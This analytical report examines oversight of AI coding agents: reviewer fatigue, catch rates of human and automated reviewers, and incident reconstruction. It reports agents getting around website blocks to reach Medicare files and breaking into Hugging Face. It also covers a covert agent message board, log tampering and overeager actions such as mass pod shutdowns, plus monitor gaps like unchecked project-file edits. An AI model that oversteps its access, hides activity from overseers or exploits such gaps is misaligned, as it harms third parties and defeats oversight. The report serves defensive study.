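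In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) let the expert's accuracy change with workload. Their software accounts for how many cases the expert has already handled, because each case it passes on makes the expert less reliable later. They cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when a typical workload was 50.

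Their fatigue curve differs from Turan's. The reviewer first improves while warming up, then declines along an S-shaped curve. In one of their examples, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and falls towards 50%. On image-classification tasks with simulated experts, their method was more accurate than earlier methods that automated the same share of cases, but the simulated experts tired in the way the method was designed to handle. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) also addresses experts whose performance changes.

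### Measured catch rates against a perfect fresh reviewer

The best available measurement for permission requests is the fall from about 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers, and neither curve resembles it. Turan's reviewer starts at 100% and, even when exhausted, does better than those testers did when fresh.

The simulation's practical lesson changes when it uses the measured rates. Suppose the reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that. If the guard escalated all 125 actions and the dangerous ones were evenly spread, about 90% of them would get through. If it escalated only 80 actions, at least 88% would get through, even if all 80 were dangerous. With a reviewer this weak, changing the number of requests makes almost no difference. The team would do better to improve the reviewer's information or add another safeguard.

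Anthropic's catch rates may be too low for Turan's simulation, however, because dangerous commands were rare in Anthropic's experiment, while two-thirds of the actions in the simulation are dangerous. Players of the browser game, who met threats far more often than Anthropic's testers, caught roughly two-thirds of them. A fresh reviewer in the simulation might do as well or better, but would probably make at least one mistake in 25 difficult cases. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers make errors even when fresh, so the simulation probably understates how many dangerous actions would get through.

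### The human study that would settle the shape

Turan proposes fitting the reliability function to data from real reviewers and suggests that even a small pilot would help. A pilot could show that even fresh reviewers make mistakes, but measuring how their reliability declines would take a much larger study.

Researchers could give each participant one planted harmful request at a randomly chosen position, such as the 1st, 10th, 25th, 50th or 100th. They would need to recruit everyone for the full session and count those who left early, because otherwise the later groups would contain only the most patient people. Turan's curve predicts no decline until the reviewer reaches capacity, while Zhang and colleagues' curve predicts an improvement first. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% between two positions would require about 105 people at each. Detecting a smaller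 fall, from 17% to 11% partway through, would require about 520 at each. The study should also measure false denials at every position, since a tired reviewer might start denying everything instead of approving it.

How many requests a guard should escalate depends on what it lets through as well as on reviewer fatigue, so an accurate fatigue curve wouldn't be enough to determine the number. A second experiment could use the same sequence of agent actions for every participant and randomly vary how many the guard escalates. The main measure would be the share of all harmful actions that ran, including those the participants never saw. If the true rates were 42% and 57%, as in Turan's simulation, the experiment would need about 170 independent harmful actions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if each participant saw several.

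Some participants in both experiments should get a break halfway through, to help separate tiredness from a learned expectation that requests are harmless. If their catch rate recovers, limiting the number of requests in a row should help. If it doesn't, a guard that removes more of the harmless requests could help even if people review as many requests as before.

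## Incident reports and near misses

Experiments like these need hundreds of harmful actions, while an incident report describes one event or a few linked ones. One case is still enough to prove a failure can happen. If staff receive an alert and the agent keeps running, alerts don't always stop agents, whatever the company's procedures require. A well-documented case can also show the order of events, and therefore where somebody could have stepped in.

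Incident reports cannot show how often a failure happens, because a rate also needs a count of the occasions when the failure could have happened but didn't. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. It found one of these incidents, an Australian case, by searching through billions of training and evaluation runs. Dividing the number of organisations by the number of runs would not give a failure rate, because one run can affect several organisations, many runs had no chance to harm an outsider, and nobody knows how many incidents the search missed.

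### How to reconstruct an incident

A team that kept the full record for every decision would have little to reconstruct. After most incidents, investigators have to piece the record together from logs, emails and testimony. Six questions cover the oversight side:

1. When did the agent act?
2. Did anyone receive a permission request or watch the run?
3. What did that person see?
4. Who noticed the problem first?
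5. Who told whom, and when?
6. What did each person do about it?

Each answer in an incident report needs a source, preferably a log or email from the day rather than a statement made months later. An answer without a source should be recorded as a gap. "Nobody asked" and "no record of whether anybody asked" need separate labels, because the first describes the oversight model and the second describes the evidence. Investigators should also convert all times to a single clock and separate what people knew on the day from what they learned later. Otherwise, a warning that looked routine at the time will seem obvious in hindsight.

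The intervals between entries show whether a delay came from monitoring, because people took too long to notice the problem, or from reporting, because they noticed it but took too long to tell anyone.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. On 23 November, the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges them into a timeline. The times in the table come from that timeline and are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

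| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| When did the agent act? | 19 June, at about 4 to 5 a.m. |
| Did anyone receive a request or watch the run? | Gap |
| What did that person see? | Gap |
| Who noticed first? | OpenAI's security team, which had documented the incident by 12 August (exact day: gap) |
| Who told whom? | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September at 2:42 a.m. Staff saw the email on 11 September at 2:12 p.m. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. |
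| What did they do? | Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September at 6 p.m. |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) gives the US date for the access, 18 June, and the Australian date for the report, 10 September. Those dates are 84 days apart, but the actual interval was just under 83 days. The difference hardly matters here, but in a faster incident, mixing time zones could make two events appear in the wrong order.

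OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the access and at least 29 more to report it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more facts first. He said it had since learned that it is better to inform people early, even with partial information. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

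OpenAI had sent that email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it waited almost 36 hours. The agency then needed about four days to confirm the problem and take the portal offline, so on the handover measures, acknowledgement came long before control. OpenAI had an earlier opportunity to tell the government, because Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met its chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is also unclear whether Altman knew about the breach by then.

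Some information also changed as it was passed up to the responsible minister. OpenAI had disclosed by email that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings. The submission to the minister on 18 September described the incident as low impact and said there was no evidence that patient records, personal information, credentials "or data" had been accessed. "Or data" may have been loose wording for other sensitive data, but a minister who read only the submission could have concluded that the agent had read nothing.

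The case can't show how well anyone supervised the agent, since the timeline mentions nobody whom it asked or who watched it run. In September, Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent had met blocks telling it "no" and found a way around them. Those blocks were automatic refusals by a website, not oversight decisions. The access therefore counts as a gap, and the harm is recorded for the system, although Albanese called the effect on privacy minor.

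An official review might have filled some of these gaps. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The public can check many of the delays against the tabled emails but can't see how the reviewers explained them.

### Hugging Face and the alerts that came first

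In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In this case, the record includes several decisions people made before the harm occurred. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date | What people saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Gap |
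| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Another alert led responders to signs that someone had taken over an internal service | They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face had found and stopped an intrusion that peaked between 11 and 13 July | It told the public and the police |
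| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems | It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

OpenAI saw the first warning signs, but Hugging Face was the first to disclose the break-in. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face did not know whose agent was responsible when it did so. OpenAI's first public account, as summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, mentioned the discovery by OpenAI's security team first, then Hugging Face's detection, and then the contact between the companies. That order may not have been meant as a chronology, but a reader would be unlikely to guess from it that OpenAI's detection came three days after Hugging Face's public notice.

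The decision on 27 June is the closest either incident comes to a reviewer approving a running task. Monitoring had worked, and the on-call staff investigated and let the run continue. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But judges who knew only what the staff knew that day, including how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, might agree with the decision. Without such a judgement, it is unclear whether the decision was a mistake.

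Stopping that run might not have been enough, either. Responders intervened on 5 July, but the agents broke into Hugging Face after evaluations resumed. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating with one another. One team had seen the board in May, and responders had come across it again in June, but the information hadn't reached the people who needed it to decide whether restarting was safe. This looks like under-escalation, which the evidence supports better than the claim that any one person made a bad call.

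CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and automatically pause work if it remains unresolved. On 27 June, staff received an alert and investigated it, so a faster one would have made little difference. The automatic pause could have helped, but only if the staff's advice to continue didn't count as resolving the problem.

OpenAI also ran its automated reviewer on some of the recorded runs and found that it would have flagged them. OpenAI had switched off the reviewer and other safeguards during the evaluation to measure the models' full abilities. The result is encouraging, but someone would still have to act on a flag, and this check doesn't measure the reviewer's false-denial rate.

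Outsiders have checked part of this record. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) points out in his summary of the investigation that they examined the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. The sighting in May and the decisions of 27 June and 5 July came before that period, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account for those events.

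Greenblatt also mentions that the agents tried to tamper with logs. Investigators should therefore compare any log an agent could have accessed with one it couldn't, such as Hugging Face's own records. One reader of the investigation's LessWrong post objected that the investigators had used AI models, including one involved in the incident, to analyse the transcripts. Another replied that OpenAI had twice let the investigators come back for more information.

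### Harm that somebody stopped

A near miss is an incident in which a decision, a safeguard or luck prevented harm. One occurred during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, when the maintainer of an open-source project rejected harmful code from an agent. Maintainers decide which proposed changes a project accepts, so the agent's overseers weren't the last people who could stop the code. If that rejection kept the code out, the case counts as a pass.

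What others could learn would depend on why the maintainer rejected the code. A maintainer who recognised the danger could explain which clue revealed it. Rejecting the code for being untidy would also have prevented harm, but a maintainer who did so might accept a neater version next time.

Willison (2026) describes a test of OpenAI models by Irregular, a security company, in which the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet but wasn't, and a model attacked the real site.

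Automated reviewers also produce near misses. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company:

- When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode refused and asked the user what to do next.
- During a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs running together) and had queued deletions that would have interrupted training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.
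- When a user asked for read-only access to billing, Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

In the third case, the administrator role was clearly excessive only because the user had asked for read-only access. The three cases show that the classifier can stop serious mistakes in real work, but Anthropic chose them for an announcement promoting auto mode and doesn't report how many mistakes the classifier missed internally. Anthropic also doesn't establish what would have happened without the classifier. A person asked to approve a shutdown of 2,000 pods might well have refused.

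Counting blocked actions doesn't show whether the blocks were correct. The same announcement reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto since mid-May had included a denial by the classifier, and presents this as evidence that the classifier was useful. Some of those denials could have been false alarms, and there were no reference answers to check them against.

### Which cases become public

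A case can be published only if someone notices it, recognises that it matters and decides to disclose it. OpenAI noticed the Medicare access only because the Hugging Face incident led it to search its old runs. Successful denials are even easier to overlook, because a blocked deletion leaves no missing files to prompt an investigation.

Companies also withhold cases they know about. OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki, and outside researchers reconstructed the episode from the site's edit history (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had known about the episode for weeks without disclosing it. The company responded that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Both OpenAI and Anthropic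 have acknowledged to Australia's parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify the victims of a breach by their agents (The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

This selection can make the same reviewer look excellent or useless. If C is the true catch rate, p the chance that a catch becomes public and q the chance that a miss does, then

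share of catches among published cases = C × p ÷ [C × p + (1 − C) × q]

Suppose a reviewer stops 60% of harmful actions. If the company publicises 20% of the catches and only 1% of the misses become public, 97% of the published cases will be catches. If the company instead publicises 1% of the catches and reporters uncover 20% of the misses, the share falls to 7%. Collecting more published cases wouldn't correct either figure.

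Incident databases are subject to the same selection. For example, the entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) indicates that the OECD's incident monitor used a news article to classify reports of an OpenAI model deleting users' files, and that an AI wrote the explanation. The AI Incident Database entry on Hugging Face likewise gathers press articles and company statements. Two databases that list the same event may therefore be relying on one source rather than confirming the event independently.

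Mandatory reporting would make the sample less dependent on what companies want to publicise. Australia plans to require companies to report incidents, and its review also recommended exploring protections for developers and others who disclose near misses. Those protections matter because reporting a near miss reveals a weakness that nobody outside the company may have noticed. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated more deeply, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

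Even complete reporting would cover only the incidents that somebody noticed. To estimate a catch rate, a company would also have to check a random sample of the runs with no reported problems, and publish how many it checked.

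## Turning recorded failures into better oversight models

After an incident, a team usually wants to fix something quickly. If a developer approved the deletion of old_results, the obvious response is to tell developers to be more careful, but that would achieve nothing if the screen never showed what the folder held. Working through seven steps makes it more likely that a change addresses the cause:

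1. Find the first step that went wrong between the agent's proposal and its effect. Later errors often follow from an earlier one.
2. Reproduce the failure by replaying the saved state through the software or showing the same request to other people. If ten other developers all deny it, the original approval may have been a slip.
3. State a rival explanation and decide which result would support it.
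4. Change one thing, so that any improvement has only one likely cause.
5. Re-test on cases that nobody used when designing the change.
6. Check what got worse, such as the false-denial rate, the time per review or the catch rate for other kinds of harm.
7. Keep the original case as a regression test, which the team reruns after every later change to see whether the fault has returned.

Even the fix that restored CrewAI's lost approvals did not fully meet steps 4 and 6, because it combined several changes and included no count of refusals.

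Once a case becomes a regression test, it is no longer unseen, so the next change has to be tested on new ones. Anthropic tests auto mode's classifier on 52 overeager actions from its employees' real sessions, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first of the classifier's two stages, so the miss rate on new cases may be higher.

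A team with few incidents of its own can use those that others have published. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes a benchmark of 69 tasks in running and maintaining software, each based on a public source such as an incident post-mortem or a vulnerability record. The source shows why an operation is destructive and which boundary an agent might cross, and a program with fixed rules checks whether the agent crossed it.

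### A fix for misleading script names

Players of the browser game on scalex.dev missed about half of the attacks hidden behind familiar script names such as `npm run analyze`, although the log above the prompt showed what the scripts did. The players misjudged these requests, but the layout may have encouraged the error by putting the evidence outside the request. This suggests the hypothesis that players would catch more of these attacks if the request included the script.

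Players may instead have read the script without understanding it. The line begins with an ordinary analysis program and passes its output through two others, the last of which sends it to an outside server. Moving the line wouldn't help someone who doesn't know those programs. Or a longer request may just look more alarming, in which case people would deny harmless scripts more often too.

Researchers could test the change in the game, where they know the failure occurs. Each new player would get one scored script request at a random point in their first run. The software would randomly show either the command alone or the command with its script underneath, and the log would stay the same for everyone. Some players would get a harmful script, and others would get a harmless script with the same name that only saves a report to the disk. The script names should be new, because anyone who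 has read about the game may recognise the old ones. The main outcomes would be the catch rate and the false-denial rate.

A test with about 64 people per group, each making one decision, would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in misses from 52.5% to 28.4% at the 5% two-sided level. The lower figure is the miss rate for the game's other data-theft attacks, so this optimistically assumes that the new display would remove the whole gap between these scripts and those attacks. Detecting a drop of ten percentage points would take about 390 people per group.

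The sample size for the harmless scripts needs a separate calculation. If people normally deny 10% of them, detecting a rise to 20% would take about 200 people per group. With 64 per group, the test would have roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting that false denials had doubled.

| Result | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Misses fall, false denials stay level | People had overlooked the script | Repeat the test during ordinary coding, without a clock |
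| Misses fall, false denials rise | Longer requests make people more suspicious | Highlight the outside server instead of showing the whole script |
| Neither changes much | People don't understand the script, or the effect is small | Add a plain description of what the script does |
| People rarely miss attacks even with the old display | The failure didn't reproduce | Run the original three scripts again |

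The display could also make some attacks harder to catch. A commenter quoted by scalex.dev points out that an agent can put malicious code in a separate file that an innocent-looking script calls. The request would then show a harmless line, which might reassure people more than the bare command does. The test should include a few such requests. If people approve them more often with the new display, the interface needs to show the files a script calls, or at least warn when the agent has recently changed them.

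### What to publish

Other teams can use a result only if it is published with the plan, the software versions and the number of harmful and harmless requests that people approved and denied. A team can describe attacks in general terms if the details would help an attacker.

Teams should publish null results too. If 40 teams each tested a useless display at the 5% level, about two would find a significant difference by chance, and one of those would probably be favourable. If only that team published, the display would look effective.

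Results should also report gaps in the data. *Ajar* (2026), which compares defences for agents, could score auto mode only on the actions that Claude Code's own agent proposed, so it says that auto mode's score covers fewer cases and marks a missing result with a dash. The researchers also tested whether something else could explain their scores. When they put the instruction to take an action in the user's message, auto mode allowed every action, presumably because it treated the message as the user's consent. They moved the instruction elsewhere so that the verdict would depend on the action.

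Excluding missing answers can make an automated reviewer look better than it is. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), which tests whether such reviewers respect a user's authorisation, keeps failed and unavailable outputs in its denominators. One reviewer gave invalid answers to 67 of 160 inputs, so excluding those would have left only 93 in its score. For human reviewers, teams should instead report how many answers are missing, and why, beside the catch rate.

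### Re-testing auto mode on withheld attacks

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety problems, worked through much of this cycle with Anthropic in a two-week pilot. According to the company's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), its testers ran three kinds of test, one of which involved inserting failures of varying severity into records of real coding sessions. They gave Anthropic a set of attacks that auto mode had missed, along with recommendations.

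Anthropic changed the classifier mainly by giving it more information about what it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested it on attacks withheld from Anthropic. The new version caught about half the attacks the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught. Across all attacks, shared and withheld, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The 2% matters because it applies to a much larger group. Out of 1,000 attacks, the old version would miss 120 and catch 880. The new version would catch 60 of those 120 but miss about 18 of the 880 that the old version caught, for a net gain of about 42. A team that re-tested only its earlier misses would report a gain of 60.

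Chance could account for some of these changes, since a classifier may answer differently when it sees the same attack twice. If chance alone were responsible, about as many attacks would move from caught to missed as from missed to caught. The 60-to-18 split suggests that the classifier improved. However, Anthropic doesn't report how many attacks Apollo used, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval.

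The larger omission is the false-denial rate, because a classifier that had merely become more suspicious would also miss fewer attacks. The extra information should help the classifier tell harmful actions from harmless ones. For example, uploading code may be routine if the repository is private but a leak if it is public. Anthropic made several changes at once, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. Apollo also produced both sets of attacks, and another team's attacks might be harder to catch.

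Apollo's post describes problems that the pilot exposed but gives no figures. A reviewer that blocks a risky change when the agent writes it may stop harmless work, while one that waits until the agent runs or publishes the change has fewer chances to intervene. Showing the reviewer more of the session gives it more context for judging an action but also exposes it to hidden instructions and raises the cost. Apollo sells monitoring software and plans to run more of these campaigns for AI companies, so it has an interest in showing that they work.

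### Predicting what a user would allow

An automated reviewer can also learn from a user's past answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested this for personal data, such as a passport number that an agent wants to send to a booking service. They recruited 205 people in the United States, who imagined training a personal assistant and answered 20 questions about sharing data. The possible answers were "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" and "never share". In five of the questions, the assistant also asked for data it didn't need.

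Participants chose "always share" for 56% of requests about entertainment but 22% about finance. They were more cautious with sensitive data such as social security numbers. Older people chose "always share" less often, and people more familiar with AI shared more. Individuals were fairly consistent within a topic and often agreed with one another, which makes it possible to predict their choices.

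The researchers gave a language model each person's earlier answers, some facts about the person, and recommendations based on people with similar preferences. It predicted 85.1% of answers correctly. Participants had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests, so a program that allowed everything would have been right 69.3% of the time. The model made about half as many errors as that program would have. Without any of the person's earlier answers, the model's accuracy was 66.9%, worse than allowing everything, though it shared less data that people wanted to withhold. With earlier answers to one to four queries, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

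The model would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the person refused, and withheld it in 14.8% of the cases where the person agreed. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the model acted only on high-confidence predictions, but these covered just 25.9% of requests, so a person would still have to answer the rest. Accuracy was also low for some of the data people care about most, such as payment details (59%).

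These figures leave out the requests on which people wanted to be asked again, because the researchers counted only "always" and "never" as correct answers. Participants gave those answers for about 45% of requests on average. The excluded requests probably include many of the hardest cases. Nobody's real data was at risk either, so people may answer differently when theirs is.

### A model trained on careless approvals

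A model can correctly predict what a user would say and still be wrong about what the user wants, because the user's answer may rest on a mistake. Participants in this study agreed to share unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they believed it was needed, and about 38% of the time when they recognised that it wasn't. A model trained on the answers of participants who wrongly believed the data was needed would treat those answers as a preference for sharing unnecessary data.

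The problem is worse for permission requests, because so many approvals may be careless. Suppose a log contains 10,000 decisions, 100 of them about harmful actions, and the reviewers catch 13.6% of the harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did. About 86 of the 100 harmful actions would be labeled "approve". A model that reproduced every decision would score 100% against the log and let those 86 actions through. If training rewarded the model only for matching the log, correcting the reviewers' mistakes would lower its score.

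Some systems use a user's past approvals to decide how often to ask for approval. *Hedwig* (2026) describes software that adjusts how independently a coding agent works to suit its user. In one test, the software responded to a simulated user's 95% approval rate by asking less often and skipping the review of low-risk plans. That is sensible if the user read the plans before approving them, but the software would do the same for a user who approved them without reading them. Hedwig limits the damage by requiring a check for certain risks, such as changes to security-sensitive files, whatever the user's history.

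A team can reduce the problem by training on reference answers from independent judges, at least for a sample of serious cases. Planted requests can also help, because if a person misses most of them, the team has little reason to treat the other actions that person approved as safe.

### Requests with no recorded answer

A second problem is that logs contain answers only for requests that somebody saw, however careful those answers are. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant reoffends only if the judge releases that person. Agent logs likewise contain no human answer for actions that a rule allows automatically and no outcome for actions that someone denies.

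*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) expresses the effect on training as

p<sub>train</sub>(i) ∝ p<sub>cand</sub>(i) × e(i)

where p<sub>cand</sub>(i) is how often the agent proposes action i, e(i) is the chance that the system executes it, and p<sub>train</sub>(i) is how often it appears in the training data. The formula works equally well if e(i) is the chance that a person reviews the action. If an automated reviewer always allows edits to a certain kind of file, e(i) is zero for those edits, and no amount of further logging will reveal that some of them were harmful.

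Anthropic's 52 overeager actions have the same selection bias. They came from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it later, so the set omits harmful actions that nobody noticed. Those may also be the hardest for a classifier to detect.

Outcomes recorded in ordinary use can leave the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that reviewers deny, almost completely unknown because denied actions never run. Suppose a reviewer answers 1,000 requests, denies 61 and approves 939, of which eight turn out to be harmful. The catch rate is 0% if none of the denied actions was harmful and 88% (61 out of 69) if all of them were. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that researchers may be able to establish only a range like this when the decision-maker knew things that the log omits. For example, a developer might have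 denied a deletion because a colleague had mentioned a broken backup.

The remedy is to give every kind of action some chance of review. According to the paper that supplies the formula, sampling at random only from actions above a cut-off isn't enough, because actions below it still have no chance of review. In an oversight test, the random sample therefore has to include actions that a rule allowed and actions that the automated reviewer blocked. Judges can examine blocked actions without running them, or run them on a copy of the system.

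For example, a team could audit a random 2% of 10,000 automatically allowed actions. If judges find three harmful actions among the 200, the best estimate is 150 harmful actions overall, with a 95% interval of about 50 to 430, which a larger sample would narrow. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) studies how to reduce auditing effort by choosing which AI decisions a person checks. In its data-labelling tests, each label comes with a confidence score, and the person's answer replaces the AI's when the two differ. Using confidence to choose what to check can save work, but an audit should still include some high-confidence decisions, or it will miss mistakes made with high confidence.

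### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. When it needs to go outside those limits, it asks the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that answers these requests in the user's place.

In OpenAI's illustration of its internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay in the sandbox and 720 go to Auto-review, which approves 713 and denies seven. The coding agent finds a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asks the user about the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have received all 720 requests. OpenAI puts the reduction in requests to users at roughly 200-fold across its own use.

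Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. If all the users' approvals were right, its false-denial rate was 0.9%. If some were careless, the 99.1% includes harmful actions that both the user and Auto-review approved.

OpenAI measured the catch rate on a combination of existing and artificial cases, because dangerous actions are rare in its own logs:

| Test | Caught |
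|---|---|
| Overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers | 90.3% |
| Prompt injections leading to stolen secrets, uploads or outside code | 99.3% |
| The same test with deletions and data tampering included | 90.2% |
| The hard version of MonitoringBench, a benchmark for monitoring software | 96.1% |

Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the extra misses in the third row weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. For MonitoringBench, they counted a run as caught if Auto-review would have rejected any action in it, so rejecting a harmless step would count as a catch even if the harmful action went ahead. They don't report how many cases each test contained.

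Results were less favourable in a test that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs. Prompt injections succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% when the model had full access without Auto-review. No attack succeeded against recent Claude models with auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

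### A stress test of auto mode

Ji and colleagues independently tested auto mode on much harder cases. They wrote 128 requests covering four kinds of work: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many items they could cover and how much damage a mistake could do. A fixed rule determined which items the user had authorised. In one request, a user asks to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" while jobs with similar names belong to other people or other tickets.

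Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something. A language model labelled each one by comparing it with the list of authorised items, and its labels matched a person's on 44 of the 50 actions the researchers checked.

| Actions | Harmful | Harmful and allowed | Harmless | Harmless and blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the classifier examined | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
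| 93 edits to project files | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |

The last row reflects auto mode's exemption for edits to project files. In this test, the project folder contained files that controlled the jobs and services. When the agent couldn't find the command for cancelling a job, it sometimes removed the job from one of these files instead. The classifier might have blocked the command, but it didn't check the edit.

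The missing commands probably made such edits more common than they would be in a well-equipped project, but the gap remains. *Shall We Approve?* used version 2.1.288 of Claude Code for its experiments and confirms that permitted file operations in the working directory still skip the classifier. The gap also affects more people than it did in April, because auto mode has been the default starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

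Even among the actions it examined, the classifier blocked harmful and harmless ones at similar rates (30% and 32%), but these totals combine tasks on which it performed very differently. Counting all actions, examined or not, auto mode blocked 15 of 32 harmful job cancellations and six of 57 harmless ones, which shows some ability to distinguish them. For service restarts, it blocked one of four harmful actions and 13 of 40 harmless ones. The agent also retried blocked restarts, so a single misunderstanding could produce several false denials.

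A similar mixture complicates another of the study's findings. Auto mode missed 94% of harmful actions when the request named a single target and 78% when it covered many, which suggests that the classifier flags large operations more readily. When the researchers looked at each task separately, the pattern was weaker and less regular, so they attribute part of it to the mix of tasks.

The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode on and 29.7% without it, a difference of about four tasks out of 128. Each setting was run once.

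Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81% with Anthropic's 17%, because their test deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. The same warning applies to auto mode's 89% catch rate on clearly dangerous commands. The test also used a version of the classifier that predates the August announcement of Anthropic's work with Apollo. Rerunning the 128 requests on the current version would show whether the extra context helps with ambiguous requests.

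### Where the automated reviewer needs a person

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly flagged the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) may not want the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good. Only the user knows what the request meant, so the software should ask a specific question, such as whether the clean-up includes the shared copies. Ji and colleagues similarly suggest asking users to confirm high-risk actions they may have authorised, instead of refusing those actions outright.

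Some of the necessary facts may also be missing from the session. As originally designed, auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the results of those commands, which keeps instructions hidden in the results from reaching it. For `rm -rf old_results`, it would receive the request to free some space and the command to delete the folder. Its input wouldn't include the list of files inside or the fact that no second copy exists, both of which the colleague who took the measurements could know.

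People also have to decide what the reviewer should protect. By default, auto mode trusts only the code repository in use, and someone has to specify which other servers and storage belong to the organisation. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review can't be relied on against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check. Catching this behaviour requires separate monitoring.

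Escalation also requires a person who can respond. When auto mode has blocked too many actions in a session, Claude Code passes control to the user, but if it is running without an interface, it stops the process instead. Stopping is safe for most tasks, but a half-finished database change may need someone to complete or reverse it.

Sending only these cases to people would give them more time for each one, but they might still decide badly. Anthropic's testers denied only 5% of the dangerous commands that auto mode had allowed. Before relying on a person as the final check, a team could plant harmful requests that its automated reviewer is known to miss and measure how many the person stops.
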